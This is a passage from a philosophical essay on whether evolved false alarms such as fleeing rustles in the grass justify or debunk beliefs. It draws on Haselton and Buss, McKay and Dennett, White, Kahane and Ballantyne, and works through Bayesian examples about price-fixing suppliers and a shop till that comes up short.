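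Haselton and Buss defended their own example, a man who wrongly thinks that a woman is interested in him, in *Error management theory and the evolution of misbeliefs* (2009). They argued that the belief may motivate him to court her, make him worry less about rejection, and sometimes help him win her over. McKay and Dennett replied that a cautious policy could motivate him just as well, and asked why selection would first give men a fear of rejection and then a false belief to calm it. McKay and Dennett found it more promising that the belief might help him win her over, because she may find his confidence attractive.

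Even when a false belief helps, we can be glad of it without having any more reason to think it true. A patient who expects to recover may live longer as a result, and his doctor may be wise not to argue, but the evidence is still the best basis for estimating his chances, with a small increase if optimism does help.

### Using lions to dismiss a belief

In arguments, people often use the evolutionary story to discredit a belief rather than to excuse it. They tell someone who suspects a cover-up that she believes in it only because her ancestors ran from rustles in the grass, and that she should therefore stop believing it.

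*You just believe that because* (White, 2010) distinguishes what causes a belief from what supports it. Someone may believe that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, and this memory both causes and supports the belief. An inherited readiness to see plots would cause a belief without supporting it, but a person with that readiness can also have good grounds. The people who first suspected the White House over Watergate would have inherited the same readiness as everyone else, and they were right.

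Philosophers have examined this kind of argument mostly in ethics, where it is called evolutionary debunking. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, describes it as an attempt to undermine the justification of beliefs about value by appealing to their evolutionary origins, and warns that a parallel argument would apply much more widely than its users intend. *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* contends that such arguments rely on an ambiguity in their central claim, which is plausible but irrelevant to whether we know anything on one reading, and relevant but false on the other.

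The lion version invites the same mistake. Selection plausibly left people with mechanisms that sometimes produce false alarms, but the person who dismisses the cover-up has those mechanisms as much as the person who suspects it. Evidence that the second person would suspect a cover-up whether or not there had been one would count against her belief, but the lion version does not provide such evidence.

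A known bias can still be a good reason to trust someone's report less. Suppose that 1 in 100 pairs of suppliers fix prices together, and a colleague says two of your suppliers are doing it. If she spots 90% of real cases and wrongly suspects 10% of innocent pairs, her report raises the chance from 1% to about 8%. If you then learn that she wrongly suspects 60% of innocent pairs, the chance falls to 1.5%. It cannot fall below the original 1%, because learning that a witness is unreliable removes her evidence without adding evidence against her claim. If she shows you messages in which the suppliers agree on a price, her bias hardly matters, since you can read the messages yourself.

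The calculation needs a measured rate of false alarms, for that person or for people making that kind of judgement. The lion argument does not provide that rate. People also miss real patterns, so someone could just as easily tell a sceptic that he is overlooking something.

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks how often we can rationally keep our own view in a disagreement by attributing a bias to our opponents. This should rarely work for a bias that all humans are supposed to share, because accusers need some reason to think they have escaped it.

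### Judging a suspected pattern now

Someone who suspects a pattern today can do the weighing that selection supposedly did for her ancestors, with better figures. Suppose a shopkeeper's till has come up short on three of a new assistant's first six shifts. Suppose also that 1 assistant in 50 steals, and that the till comes up short on half of a thief's shifts but, through miscounting, on only a tenth of an honest assistant's. Three short shifts out of six are then about 21 times as likely with a thief as with an honest assistant. The odds of theft rise from 1:49 to about 21:49, a probability of 30%, so the pattern is evidence of theft, but the assistant is still probably honest.

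Her decision should depend on the harm each mistake would do in her shop now. If checking the till after each shift costs her £2 in time, and catching a thief sooner would save her £40, she should check whenever the chance of theft is above 5%. If dismissing an honest assistant would be nine times as bad as keeping a thief, she should dismiss him only if the chance is above 90%. At 30%, she should check the till and keep the assistant, and neither decision requires her to change her estimate.

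The shopkeeper can take the precaution without believing the assistant is dishonest by using a test from McKay and Dennett's discussion of crossing the road. Most people who look both ways would still bet on an empty road if they had to bet their lives one way or the other, which would make both mistakes equally bad. On the same terms, if she thought there was a 30% chance that the assistant was dishonest, she would bet on his honesty.

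She also learns something by checking, unlike someone who runs from a rustle. If the till is right after each of the next three shifts, the chance of theft drops to 7%. That is still above 5%, so she should keep checking his till even though she would then think he is very probably honest.
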